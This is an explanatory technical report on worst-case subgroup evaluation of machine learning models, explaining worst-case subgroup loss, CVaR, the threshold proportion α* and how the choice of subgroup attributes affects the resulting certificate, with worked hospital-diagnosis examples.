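# Minimum subgroup size thresholds in worst-case evaluation of machine learning models

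## Why average performance can hide failures in small groups

Worst-case subgroup evaluation measures a machine learning model's average performance on the subgroup where it does worst, rather than on the whole population. Every imperfect model does badly on someone, so the evaluator must set a minimum proportion, α, which is the smallest share of the data a subgroup can make up and still count. The method grew out of research on fairness and on models that fail in new settings.

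### Loss and the average

A machine learning model takes in a description of a case, such as a patient's age and medical history or the pixels of a photograph, and returns a prediction. To test the model, evaluators compare its predictions with the true answers on cases not used in training, called the evaluation data. The loss is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, it can be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. For a drug dose, it is often the squared difference between the predicted and correct doses. The average loss over the N evaluation cases estimates how well the model will do on new cases from the same population. When the loss is 0 or 1, this average is the error rate.

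An average error rate weights every case equally, so a group affects it only in proportion to its size. Suppose a diagnostic model errs on 2% of most patients but on 20% of a group that makes up 5% of the population. Out of 10,000 patients, the model errs on 190 of the 9,500 in the majority and 100 of the 500 in the small group, for an overall error rate of 2.9%. If the small group had the same error rate as everyone else, the overall rate would be 2.0%. The increase from 2.0% to 2.9% is real in relative terms, but someone who sees only the 2.9% cannot tell that one group fares much worse, because a model that errs on 2.9% of every group has the same overall rate. If the group made up 1% of the population instead of 5%, the overall rate would be about 2.2%.

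The same weighting applies during training, since the standard procedure minimizes a model's average loss on the training data. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) call the result representation disparity, meaning low loss overall but high loss in a minority group that contributed little to the average. Their example is speech recognition, where systems with high overall accuracy make systematically more errors on minority accents.

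### Why a list of named groups is not enough

Breaking the average down by attributes such as sex, age band and ethnicity, and looking at the worst-performing group, can reveal failures that the average hides. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026), a paper on language models that stand in for human survey respondents, recommends reporting worst-group performance next to the average for this reason. The advice is useful, but evaluators can only break results down by recorded attributes, and they have to guess in advance which groups matter.

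It is hard to guess which groups a model harms because the harm can fall on a combination of attributes, such as race and gender. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which half of a population is black and half white, and each race is half men and half women. A classifier gives a positive label only to black men and white women, so each race and each gender receives positive labels at the same 50% rate, even though black women and white men receive none.

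| Share who receive a positive label | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A classifier can give the positive label to 50% of each race and 50% of each gender, but never to a black woman or a white man. An auditor who checks race and gender separately would miss this. Kearns and colleagues call it fairness gerrymandering, and it can happen without anybody intending it. According to the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a 2019 follow-up by the same group found that common methods for making classifiers fair often satisfied their constraints on single attributes while substantially violating them at the intersections of those attributes.

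Dosing of warfarin, a blood thinner, is a medical example of this pattern. The right dose can differ by a factor of ten between patients, and physicians traditionally find it by trial and error. *Estimation of the warfarin dose with clinical and pharmacogenetic data* (2009) describes a dosing formula built from the clinical and genetic records of 4,043 patients and checked on another 1,009. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) takes the best prediction model for these data and breaks down its squared error, measured on the square root of the dose, by age, by race, and by both together. The error was similar across age bands and across races, but it varied widely across combinations of the two. The error for one age band is an average over all the races within it, so a high error for one race and a low error for another can cancel out.

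In this research, the variables that can define subgroups, here age and race, are called the subgroup attributes and written Z. The conditional risk, μ(Z), is the model's expected loss among cases with given values of those attributes. The three warfarin breakdowns show the conditional risk for three choices of Z.

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, trained a model to detect an enlarged heart on chest X-rays and tested it on 22,281 images, where its accuracy was 0.87. Across groups defined from the dataset's unusually thorough annotations (sex, age, race, body mass, the angle of the X-ray, other illnesses), accuracy ranged from 0.80 to 0.94. The researchers then had a clustering algorithm sort the images into 15 groups without using the annotations. Each group held between roughly 1% and 20% of the test images,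 and accuracy in the worst was 0.61. That figure calls for some caution, partly because the algorithm could use the model's own predictions, and the worst group consists largely of images that the model labels positive almost regardless of the truth. The share of patients with an enlarged heart also differed considerably between groups, which itself affects accuracy. But the model was also much worse in that group at ranking sick patients above healthy ones, a measure that does not depend on how common the illness is. The annotated groups therefore did miss a weakness in the model, and most developers have far fewer annotations. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review of medical AI devices approved in the United States in which fewer than 4% came with any information on race or ethnicity.

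Combining d yes-or-no attributes defines 2^d groups, which is more than a million for 20 attributes. Kearns and colleagues proved that searching these groups for the worst violation is computationally hard in the worst case, although ordinary learning algorithms often manage it in practice. Allowing any set of people to count as a group creates another problem, because every imperfect model fails completely on the set of people it got wrong. Kearns and colleagues point out that this is a form of overfitting. A useful test therefore has to restrict what counts as a subgroup. Worst-case subgroup evaluation allows only subgroups that the chosen attributes can define and that make up at least a minimum proportion of the data.

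### When the mix of groups changes

A group that is small in the evaluation data may not be small in deployment. Distribution shift is any difference between the population used to test a model and the population it is used on. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa et al., 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets, covers two common kinds. In domain generalization, the model is applied to groups that were absent from its training data, such as patients at a new hospital. In subpopulation shift, the groups were all in the training data and only their proportions differ.

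Subpopulation shift changes each group's share of the population but not the model's average loss on that group. If group d has share q_d and average loss L_d, the overall average loss is the sum of q_d × L_d over all groups, so it can rise when only the shares change. If the diagnostic model from before is moved to a clinic where the badly served group is 30% of patients instead of 5%, its error rate becomes 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 20% = 7.4%. That is more than double the 2.9% that the evaluator reported, although its error rate within each group is unchanged. On a WILDS dataset for classifying land use from satellite images, Koh and colleagues report 55.3% accuracy on images from the Americas and 32.8% on images from Africa, which is the average accuracy for a user who works only in Africa.

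Testing a model on its worst subgroup also tests how it handles changes in subgroup proportions. If the average loss in every sufficiently large subgroup stays below some level, so does the average loss in any population that only mixes those subgroups in new proportions, because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term.

This argument applies only to what the data cover. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, note that records from an emergency department cannot be used to determine how a model will perform in intensive care, where some events happen that never happen in an emergency department. Reweighting the data also does not account for a change that makes outwardly similar cases harder to predict. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, give the example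 of predicting reoffending from the type of crime. If income or location also matters but was not recorded, the relationship between type of crime and reoffending may differ from group to group.

### Robust training and robust evaluation

A method is distributionally robust if it judges or trains a model by its worst result over a set of possible populations instead of by one average. Using a very narrow set adds little information beyond the ordinary average, while a very wide set includes populations so contrived that no model does well on them. In worst-case subgroup evaluation, the set consists of all subgroups that the attributes Z can define and that contain at least a proportion α of the data.

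Researchers use this idea in both training and evaluation. Robust training searches for a model with the lowest possible worst-case loss. The worst population may change each time the model does, so the procedure has to keep finding it again. Robust evaluation only has to find the worst population for a finished model. It requires the losses on the evaluation data and the attributes of each case, but no information about how the model was built. Subbaswamy and colleagues envision a third-party reviewer doing this evaluation with a fixed model and a fixed test set.

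Training a model to perform well on its worst-served groups is more ambitious than measuring its performance on them, but it is difficult with large models. Li and colleagues observe that the robust training procedure of Duchi and colleagues requires solving an optimization problem with n² variables at each step, where n is the number of training cases, so 10,000 cases give 100 million variables. Large neural networks can also fit their training data so closely that their training losses do not show which groups will do badly later. A less computationally demanding form of robust training minimizes the worst loss over a list of named groups. However, *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) proves that when the list is incomplete, such training may not help an omitted group and may even leave it worse off than ordinary training would. Evaluation avoids the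 computational burden but does not fix the model. Subbaswamy and colleagues suggest that developers use a badly served subgroup to guide further work on the model, or describe it to users in a kind of warning label.

### How the idea developed

Work on training removed the need to name the groups. Hashimoto and colleagues considered online services that do not know which demographic group a user belongs to, or even how many groups there are. They worried about a feedback loop in which users whom a model serves badly tend to leave, the next round of training data contains fewer people like them, and the next model serves them worse. In one simulation, two groups began with 1,000 users each and similar accuracy, and one had almost no users left after 500 rounds of retraining. Hashimoto and colleagues showed that a developer can limit the loss of every group while knowing only a lower bound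 on the size of the smallest. The developer minimizes the worst loss over all populations within a certain statistical distance of the observed one. That distance must be greater when the smallest group is smaller. On their measure, it is 16 if the smallest group is 20% of users and 361 if it is 5%.

A set this wide is too cautious because it includes populations made up of cases that went badly by chance, which no attribute would pick out. Duchi and colleagues narrowed it to subgroups that differ in the model's inputs and make up at least a given proportion of the data, and trained models against the worst of these. Their method uses the expected loss of cases with given inputs, so one unlucky outcome does not make a bad subgroup. In a toy problem, they fitted one straight line through the origin to data on both sides of zero. Ordinary training badly underestimated the worst-case loss, the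 wider kind of robust training overestimated it, and only the narrower kind chose a line that fitted both sides.

Two groups of researchers then turned from training to evaluation at about the same time. Li, Namkoong and Xia applied Duchi and colleagues' definition of a subgroup to finished models in a 2021 conference paper, which they extended in 2024. The journal *Mathematics of Operations Research* later published *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-Case Subpopulations*. In another 2021 conference paper, Subbaswamy and colleagues let the evaluator hold part of the population fixed. The evaluator can then test, for example, how a diagnostic model performs if doctors change how often they order a certain blood test while the patients stay the same.

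An evaluator can use such a test in two ways. The first is to fix the minimum subgroup size, say 20% of the data, and find the highest average loss in any subgroup at least that large. This is the worst-case subgroup loss, W_α. The second is to fix the highest average loss the evaluator will accept and find the smallest subgroup size at which the test still guarantees it. This size is the threshold proportion, α*. A smaller α* is better because the guarantee covers smaller subgroups. If α* is 5%, the model has acceptable average loss in every subgroup, defined by the chosen attributes, that makes up at least 5% of the data.

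## From worst-case subgroup loss to a threshold proportion

The worst-case subgroup loss and the threshold proportion both depend on a precise definition of a subgroup. Suppose a hospital tests a diagnostic model, counting a loss of 1 for each wrong diagnosis and 0 for each right one. The subgroup attributes Z are the patient's age (under 65, or 65 and over) and home (in a city or in the countryside), which together divide the patients into four cells.

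| Cell | Share of patients | Conditional risk μ(Z) |
|---|---|---|
| Younger, city | 50% | 0.04 |
| Older, city | 30% | 0.08 |
| Younger, country | 15% | 0.20 |
| Older, country | 5% | 0.50 |

The overall error rate is 0.50 × 0.04 + 0.30 × 0.08 + 0.15 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.099. The hospital accepts an error rate of up to 0.25 in any subgroup, so the acceptable loss ℓ̄ is 0.25. The definitions treat the four conditional risks as known, but in practice an evaluator would have to estimate them from data.

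### What counts as a subgroup

Li and colleagues define a subgroup as one component of a mixture. Let P describe how the patients are spread over the values of Z, which here means 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%. Now split the patients into two parts, with a share a in the first part and 1 − a in the second. If Q and R describe how the two parts are spread over the values of Z, then

P = a × Q + (1 − a) × R.

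Any Q that can come out of such a split with a ≥ α is a subgroup. The worst-case subgroup loss is then

W_α = the highest value of E_Q[μ(Z)] over all such Q,

where E_Q is the average over the members of Q. (Strictly it is a supremum, the smallest number that no subgroup's average exceeds.)

A subgroup can include only part of a cell. All the older country patients (5% of the population) and a third of the younger country patients (another 5%) form a subgroup with 10% of the population. Half its members have a conditional risk of 0.50 and half have 0.20, so its average loss is 0.35. Any third of the younger country patients gives the same result, because the definition uses only Z, which is the same for all of them. The evaluator therefore cannot select the patients whom the model happened to misdiagnose.

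*Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations* (Jeong and Namkoong, 2020) applies the same construction outside machine learning, to studies of medical and social treatments. It computes the worst average treatment effect over all subpopulations that make up at least a proportion α of the study population, to check whether a finding would hold in a different population.

### The average of the worst share

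The worst subgroup in the example consists of the patients with the highest conditional risk, added in descending order until the group makes up a share α of the population. Everyone outside the group has a conditional risk no higher than anyone inside, so replacing members with outsiders or adding more people cannot raise the group's average risk.

| Minimum proportion α | Worst subgroup | W_α |
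|---|---|---|
| 5% | All older country patients | 0.50 |
| 10% | The same, plus a third of younger country patients | 0.35 |
| 20% | All country patients | 0.275 |
| 50% | All country patients and all older city patients | 0.158 |
| 100% | Everyone | 0.099 |

W_α is therefore the average conditional risk among the α share of the population for whom that risk is highest. Investors have long used this kind of average, called conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), to describe a portfolio's losses in its worst outcomes. The finance literature usually labels it by the share left out, so CVaR at level 0.95 is the average of the worst 5%. Subbaswamy and colleagues follow that convention, so their α is one minus the α used here.

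The average is over conditional risks, not individual losses. If the evaluator ranked patients by their individual losses, the worst 5% would all be misdiagnosed, and their average loss would be 1 rather than 0.50.

The common description of CVaR as the average of everything above a cutoff is wrong when a whole cell sits exactly at the cutoff. In the example, the cutoff for α = 10% is 0.20. Averaging everyone at or above 0.20 includes all the country patients and gives 0.275, while averaging only those above it gives 0.50. The correct value, 0.35, includes a third of the cell at the cutoff. Such ties are less common with continuous attributes such as exact age and income, so averaging everything above the cutoff is usually safe there.

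### How far the mix of cases can move

W_α is also an upper bound on the model's average loss in any new population where no type of case is more than 1/α times as common as in the evaluation data. With α = 20%, each type can be at most five times as common. These are the same populations as before, described differently.

To see why, suppose first that Q is a subgroup that makes up a share a of the population P, where a is at least α. If a type of patient makes up a share q of Q, it makes up at least a × q of P, because every member of Q belongs to P. The type is then at most 1/a times as common in Q as in P, and 1/a is no more than 1/α. Now suppose instead that Q is any population in which no type is more than 1/α times as common as in P. Then α times a type's share of Q is never more than its share of P. Subtracting α × Q from P and rescaling the remainder so that its shares add up to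 100% gives a population R. This means P = α × Q + (1 − α) × R, so Q is a subgroup with share α. Duchi and colleagues prove the equivalence along these lines.

The example gives the same number either way. At α = 20%, the older country patients can rise from 5% to 25% of the population and the younger ones from 15% to 75%. That leaves no city patients, and the error rate is 0.25 × 0.50 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.275, which is the W_20% in the table. The definition limits how much more common a type of case can become but not how much rarer, so it covers a clinic that sees no city patients.

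An evaluator can use the factor 1/α to check whether a given α covers a change they expect. In the earlier example of a model moved to a new clinic, the badly served group rose sixfold, from 5% to 30% of patients, so covering the change requires an α of one sixth, or about 16.7%. The worst-case loss at that α is 7.4%, which equals the error rate at the clinic. At α = 20% it is only 6.5%, so an evaluator who used that value would have underestimated the clinic's error rate.

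Subbaswamy and colleagues express the same limit as a distance between populations, namely the logarithm of the largest factor by which any event becomes more common. For α = 20%, the distance is ln 5, or about 1.61, though most people will find "up to five times as common" easier to judge. Both versions assume that the model's error rate within each cell stays the same.

### A formula with one unknown

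With four cells, anyone can find the worst subgroup by hand. With many attributes, some of them continuous, there are infinitely many candidate subgroups, and researchers use an equivalent formula, called the dual form:

W_α = the lowest value, over all numbers η, of η + E[(μ(Z) − η)₊] / α.

Here E is the average over the whole population, and (x)₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. For a given cutoff η, we calculate how far each patient's conditional risk exceeds η, counting 0 if it does not. We average these excesses over everyone, divide by α, and add η back. The final value is the lowest result over all cutoffs.

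The formula works because every cutoff η gives an upper limit on the loss of every subgroup. A subgroup's average loss equals η plus the average amount by which its members differ from η. Counting the members below η as 0 instead of as negative numbers cannot lower that figure. No type of patient is more than 1/α times as common in the subgroup as in the population, so the subgroup's average excess over η is at most 1/α times the population's. Adding η gives the expression above. This limit equals the worst subgroup's loss when η is the conditional risk at which the worst α share begins, because that subgroup then contains everyone above η and nobody below it.

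For α = 10%, a cutoff of 0.08 leaves an average excess of 0.15 × 0.12 + 0.05 × 0.42 = 0.039, and the formula gives 0.08 + 0.039/0.10 = 0.47. A cutoff of 0.30 leaves an average excess of 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.010 and gives 0.40. The best cutoff is 0.20, which leaves an average excess of 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015 and gives 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35, as in the table. The other two results are too high, but they are still valid upper bounds.

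Subbaswamy and colleagues derive the dual form with Lagrange multipliers, a standard method for maximizing something under a constraint. Here the constraint is the subgroup's size, and η comes from its multiplier. The best selection rule includes a type of case if its conditional risk is above η and excludes it if the risk is below. An evaluator can then search for one number instead of searching over infinitely many populations. The expression is also convex in η, so the search cannot get stuck at a local minimum that isn't the global one. Duchi and colleagues add that if all conditional risks lie between 0 and a maximum M, the best η does too.

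### The threshold proportion

Li and colleagues write the threshold proportion in symbols as

α* = inf{α : W_α ≤ ℓ̄},

where inf means the smallest value that meets the condition, or the limit if there is no smallest. The robustness certificate is the statement that every subgroup with at least a share α* of the population has an average loss of at most ℓ̄.

A single threshold makes sense only if a model that passes the test at one α also passes at every larger α. This holds because W_α never rises as α grows. Every subgroup with at least 20% of the population also has at least 10%, so raising α from 10% to 20% only removes candidates from the search. The robustness curve, which plots W_α against α, therefore starts at the highest conditional risk and falls or stays level until it reaches the overall average at α = 100%. The curve also has no jumps, so if it crosses the acceptable loss ℓ̄,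 W_α equals ℓ̄ at the threshold.

For the hospital, W_α is 0.275 at α = 20%, which is above the limit of 0.25, and 0.158 at α = 50%, which is within it. Between these two values of α, the worst subgroup contains all the country patients and some of the older city patients, and the dual form with η = 0.08 gives W_α = 0.08 + 0.039/α. Setting this equal to 0.25 gives α* = 0.039/0.17, or about 22.9%. Every subgroup with at least that share of the patients has an error rate of at most 0.25. For any smaller share, at least one subgroup has an error rate above 0.25, although many others may be within the limit.

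The answer depends on the limit, and at either end it needs careful reading.

| Acceptable loss ℓ̄ | Threshold proportion α* |
|---|---|
| Below 0.099 | No certificate |
| 0.099 | 100% |
| 0.158 | 50% |
| 0.20 | 32.5% |
| 0.25 | 22.9% |
| 0.30 | 15% |
| 0.49 | 5.2% |
| 0.50 or more | 0 |

If the limit is below the overall average loss, the model fails on the population as a whole, so no α satisfies the condition and there is no threshold. If every conditional risk is within the limit, W_α is acceptable however small α is, and α* = 0. The certificate then covers every subgroup that Z can define. Individual patients may still be misdiagnosed, because conditional risks are averages. A model with the same conditional risk for everyone has a flat robustness curve, so either α* = 0 or no threshold exists.

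α* jumps only once in the table. It falls towards 5% as the limit rises towards 0.50, then drops to 0 when the limit reaches 0.50. The worst cell holds 5% of the patients and has an error rate of 0.50, so a limit just below that rules out the whole cell.

Engineers and financial mathematicians have studied the same quantity under the name buffered probability of exceedance. Mafusalov, Shapiro and Uryasev (2015), in *Estimation and Asymptotics for Buffered Probability of Exceedance*, define it as the probability of the upper tail of a distribution whose average equals a given limit. This reverses the CVaR calculation, which starts with the size of the tail and finds its average. *Multi-period Mean-Buffered Probability of Exceedance in Defined Contribution Portfolio Optimization* (2025) applies both to pension savings. An investor can fix a probability and find the average final wealth in that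 share of worst outcomes, or fix a "disaster level" of wealth and find the probability of the worst outcomes whose average equals that level.

The buffered probability of the conditional risks equals α* whenever a certificate exists. But Mafusalov and colleagues also set it to 1 when the limit ℓ̄ is below the overall average. Someone using their formula could mistake this 1 for a certificate for the whole population, even though the model has failed the test. It is safer to compare the overall average with ℓ̄ first.

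### Why a small failing cell can give a large threshold

Only one of the hospital's four cells is above the limit, and it holds 5% of the patients. The certificate starts at 22.9% rather than 5% because a subgroup can combine the failing cell with others. The younger country patients have an error rate of 0.20, which is within the limit. Combined with the older country patients, they make up 20% of the population and have an error rate of 0.275. The combined group's error rate stays above 0.25 until it also includes about a tenth of the older city patients.

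Splitting cells is not the main reason for the gap. Even if subgroups had to consist of whole cells, the country patients would be a subgroup with 20% of the population and an unacceptable error rate. The pooled group could also occur in practice. At a rural clinic that sees only country patients, in the same ratio of old to young, the model would have an error rate of 0.275, so the hospital would be wrong to assure the clinic that the model stays within the limit.

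The same gap appears in other fields. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2019), in *Minimizing Buffered Probability of Exceedance by Progressive Hedging*, give the example of hurricanes that reach land in the United States. About 4% of them cause more than $50 billion in damage, but the worst 10% cause $50 billion on average. The 4% measures only how often damage exceeds $50 billion, not by how much. The 10% is larger because the most destructive storms raise the average enough for the group to include some that cause less than $50 billion in damage. These milder storms are the "buffer" in "buffered probability of exceedance".

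The size of the buffer depends on the failing cell's error rate. If the older country patients had an error rate of 0.26 instead of 0.50, they would still be above the limit, but α* would be 6%. If the model misdiagnosed all of them, α* would be 37.6%. In all three cases, people in failing cells make up 5% of the population.

The buffer also depends on patients whose error rate is acceptable. If the younger country patients in the original example had an error rate of 0.04 instead of 0.20, α* would fall from 22.9% to 12.4%, even though the failing cell would not change. The threshold would fall because the patients added to the older country patients to form a larger group would have a lower error rate. A developer can therefore improve α* without improving the model for the patients it serves worst, so the hospital should look at the conditional risks as well as the threshold.

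The threshold proportion is more complicated than the share of patients in failing cells, but it is much more stable. If the hospital tightened its limit from 0.20 to 0.199, the cell of younger country patients would fail, and the share of patients in failing cells would jump from 5% to 20%. The threshold proportion would rise only from 32.5% to 32.8%. This stability matters because evaluators only have estimates of the conditional risks, and small errors can push a cell across the limit.

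*Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability Distributions* (Norton, Khokhlov and Uryasev, 2018) derives the buffered probability for several standard distributions, which shows how far α* can exceed the share of people above the limit. If conditional risks followed an exponential distribution, in which high values become steadily rarer, α* would be e (about 2.7) times that share. For a Pareto distribution, which has more extreme values, the multiple is larger, and it is 4 when the shape parameter is 2. The hospital's multiple is about 4.6. These formulas apply when the limit is at least the overall average, and real conditional risks need not follow either distribution. Still, they suggest that a threshold several times the share of people in failing cells is not unusual.

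### A quick bound from the average loss

An evaluator who knows only the average loss can already put an upper limit on α*, provided that losses are never negative. Out of 1,000 patients, the model misdiagnoses 99. A subgroup with an error rate above 0.25 has more than one error for every four members, and there are only 99 errors to go round, so it has fewer than 396 members. Every subgroup with at least 39.6% of the patients must therefore be acceptable. In general,

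α* ≤ average loss / ℓ̄,

as long as the average loss is itself acceptable. The dual form gives the same result. With η = 0 it becomes W_α ≤ average loss / α, and the right-hand side equals ℓ̄ when α is the average loss divided by ℓ̄.

The bound can be computed without estimating the conditional risks, and it holds whatever attributes define the subgroups, because the overall average does not depend on them. But it is often weak. An evaluator who relies on the average loss alone can guarantee acceptable performance in every subgroup that makes up at least 5% of the population only if that average is at most a twentieth of the acceptable loss.

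The average also gives little indication of how far α* falls below the bound. Three models with the same error rate of 0.099 can have very different values of α*. The first errs equally often in every cell, so its α* is 0. The second is the hospital's model, with an α* of 22.9%. The third never errs on 70% of patients and errs on 33% of the rest. Its α* is 39.6%, exactly at the bound, because all its errors fall on 30% of patients and a subgroup with 39.6% of patients can contain them all.

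With the conditional risks in hand, an evaluator can replace the bound with an exact answer. Norton and colleagues give a formula that finds the threshold directly, without calculating W_α at one proportion after another:

α* = the lowest value, over all γ below ℓ̄, of E[(μ(Z) − γ)₊] / (ℓ̄ − γ).

The expression above holds when ℓ̄ lies between the average and the highest conditional risk. It follows from the dual form, with γ in place of η. W_α is acceptable if some cutoff γ makes γ + E[(μ(Z) − γ)₊]/α no greater than ℓ̄, and solving this inequality for α gives the expression. As with W_α, every cutoff gives an upper limit, here on the threshold proportion, and the smallest of these limits is the exact value.

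| Cutoff γ | Average excess over γ | Limit on α* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.099 | 39.6% |
| 0.04 | 0.059 | 28.1% |
| 0.08 | 0.039 | 22.9% |
| 0.12 | 0.031 | 23.8% |
| 0.20 | 0.015 | 30.0% |

The first row is the quick bound. The second row requires almost as little information and uses the lowest conditional risk in the population as the cutoff. If the evaluator knows that the model errs on at least 4% of patients in every cell, the average excess is 0.099 − 0.04, and the limit on α* drops from 39.6% to 28.1%.

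The quick bound can fail when losses are negative, as they can be if the evaluator measures loss as cost minus benefit. Suppose half the population has a conditional risk of −0.10 and the other half 0.30. The average is 0.10, so with an acceptable loss of 0.25 the quick bound would be 40%. But the higher-risk half is itself a subgroup with an average loss of 0.30, so a certificate covering all subgroups of 40% or more would be false. Using the lowest possible loss, −0.10, as the cutoff gives (0.10 + 0.10)/(0.25 + 0.10), or about 57%, which is the true threshold in this example.

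## Which attributes may define a subgroup

A threshold proportion is meaningful only for the subgroup attributes Z that the evaluator has chosen. The hospital's 22.9% applies to subgroups defined by age and home. With the same model, patients and limit of 0.25, other choices of Z give thresholds from 0 to 39.6%.

| Subgroup attributes Z | W_α at α = 5% | W_α at α = 20% | Threshold α* |
|---|---|---|---|
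| None | 0.099 | 0.099 | 0 |
| Age | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Home | 0.275 | 0.275 | 22.6% |
| Age and home | 0.50 | 0.275 | 22.9% |
| All inputs and the true diagnosis | 1.00 | 0.495 | 39.6% |

An evaluator who used age alone would find an error rate of 0.077 among younger patients and 0.14 among older ones. Both are within the limit, so α* is 0 and the certificate covers every subgroup defined by age. The country patients still have an error rate of 0.275, but grouping patients by age does not isolate them. A developer could therefore get a flattering certificate by leaving out the attribute that would reveal the high error rate.

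Adding an attribute can never lower W_α. An evaluator who knows age and home can still select every subgroup defined by age alone, along with many others, so the worst subgroup is at least as bad as before. Because W_α does not fall at any α, the robustness curve meets the acceptable loss at the same proportion or a larger one, and α* cannot fall either. If the new attribute carries no further information about the loss, both stay the same. These results hold for the exact conditional risks but can fail for estimates, which are noisy.

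A certificate for a list of attributes also holds for any shorter list drawn from it, but a certificate for the shorter list may not hold for the full one. Two models' thresholds are comparable only if the evaluator used the same attributes Z for both.

### From a single variable to the full record

In the least demanding case, Z, the set of attributes that may define a subgroup, contains only one variable. For example, popular image datasets come mostly from western Europe and the United States, and a developer may only want a model that works equally well in different places. Duchi and colleagues point out that Z can then be location alone.

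Each added attribute lets the evaluator define narrower subgroups. Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024) give an example in *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*. If subgroups are defined by age, race and sex, one can consist of Black men under 30, but it must have the same mix of illnesses as all the Black men under 30 in the data. If illnesses are also included, the subgroup can be narrowed to those with sickle cell disease or type 1 diabetes. For warfarin dosing, Li and colleagues define subgroups using all the model's inputs, including genetic markers. They call this extra conservative, but argue that a dosing model should work for every kind of patient.

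An even stricter choice of Z also includes the label, which is the true answer the model should predict. Z then covers changes in the share of patients with each diagnosis, such as those in an epidemic. Nobody can use the label to pick out a subgroup in advance, however, because a doctor who already knew the diagnosis would not need the model.

Li and colleagues tried this with models that sort satellite images into 62 categories of land use. They first defined subgroups by region and year, then added the label, and the worst-case loss rose sharply. Adding an attribute cannot lower the worst-case loss, so the size of the increase is more informative than its direction. The increase was large because some categories are much harder to recognize than others. In another comparison, adding the label made no significant difference because Z already contained a numerical encoding of each category's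 name, which identifies the category.

### When the certificate only repeats the average

The strictest choice of Z contains all the inputs and the label. If the model always gives the same prediction for the same inputs, Z then determines whether the prediction is right. The conditional risk of each case is its own loss, so the evaluator is again selecting the patients whom the model happened to misdiagnose.

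Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and let e be the error rate. The worst subgroup takes the misclassified cases first. If α is at most e, there are enough of them to fill the subgroup, and its average loss is 1. If α is larger than e, the subgroup contains every error plus some correct cases, and its average loss is e/α. So

W_α = min(1, e/α).

Setting e/α equal to the acceptable loss gives

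α* = e / ℓ̄,

provided that ℓ̄ is at least e and below 1. A model with a 5% error rate and a limit of 20% gets a threshold of 25%. This is the quick bound from the average loss, which has now become exact. Every model with a 5% error rate gets the same 25%, whether it spreads its errors evenly or makes all of them in one village. The evaluator has put every available attribute into Z and learned nothing beyond the average.

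The collapse can also occur without the label in Z if the inputs determine the answer, as when a photograph plainly shows which animal is in it. Including all the inputs in Z is then enough, because they determine whether a prediction is right. If patients with identical records can have different outcomes, however, the conditional risks given the inputs can lie between 0 and 1, and the certificate can still be informative.

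The same problem affects robust training. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) studied training against all populations within a certain statistical distance of the data. They proved that with right-or-wrong loss, models rank in the same order by worst-case error as by average error, as long as the worst-case error is below 1. In *Boosted CVaR Classification*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) proved a similar result for CVaR, assuming that each input has one true label. Their proof uses the formula above. Since min(1, e/α) never falls as e rises, the classifier with the lowest average error also has the lowest CVaR, so robust training cannot lower the CVaR further.

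Zhai and colleagues found that a model can reduce its worst-case error by choosing its answers partly at random. Suppose five classifiers are each right 90% of the time, and no two misclassify the same case. Each classifier alone has an error rate of 1 on its worst 10% of cases. A system that picks one of the five at random for each prediction is still right 90% of the time, but its expected error rate on its worst 10% is 0.2, because the risk of error is spread over half the population. A practical weakness is that someone refused a credit card could keep applying until the system approved them.

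Hu and colleagues instead restrict the populations, because they attribute the collapse partly to letting every case have its own weight. In their method, users group the data by class, time or place, and only the groups' proportions can change. On Adult, a census dataset for predicting income, ordinary training gave an error rate of 15.3%, which rose to 30.4% under the worst allowed change in class proportions. Training against such changes raised the average error to 18.7% but lowered the worst-case error to 19.1%, a difference between the models that the unrestricted test cannot detect.

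Graded losses, such as squared error, do not collapse in this way, but a Z that contains everything still causes problems. In Duchi and colleagues' toy problem, 15% of the points lie to the left of zero and follow an exact pattern, while the other 85% are to the right and are noisy. The line fitted by ordinary training has an average loss of 1 on the left and about 0.8 on the right, so it serves the left-hand group worse. Yet a worst-case subset chosen by individual losses consists mostly of right-hand points that were unlucky with the noise, so a developer working on those cases would be trying to predict random variation.

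### Holding some variables fixed

So far, all the attributes in Z could shift together. In Subbaswamy and colleagues' 2021 method, the evaluator chooses variables F, whose distribution must stay fixed, and variables S, whose distribution may shift given F. For example, test ordering can change while the patient population stays the same. For each value of F, the method selects the same share α of patients, taking those with the highest conditional risk.

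In symbols, let h(F, S) be the fraction of each type of patient that goes into the subgroup. The worst-case loss is the highest value of

E[h(F, S) × μ(F, S)] / α, subject to E[h(F, S) | F] = α for every value of F.

The dual form then has a separate cutoff for each value of F, instead of a single cutoff η for the whole population.

Suppose the hospital expects more of its patients to be older, but still expects 80% to live in the city. It holds home fixed and lets only age shift. At α = 20%, the worst case is that all patients in both places are older, which gives an error rate of 0.80 × 0.08 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.164, compared with 0.275 when home could shift too. No change in age alone can push the error rate above 0.164, so with a limit of 0.25 the threshold falls from 22.9% to 0. This better certificate covers fewer changes, so the hospital could not use it to reassure a clinic that sees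 only country patients.

The 2021 paper reverses the meaning α has here, and uses Z for the variables held fixed and W for those that shift. The 2024 paper, which shares several authors with it, uses α for the subgroup's size, as this report does.

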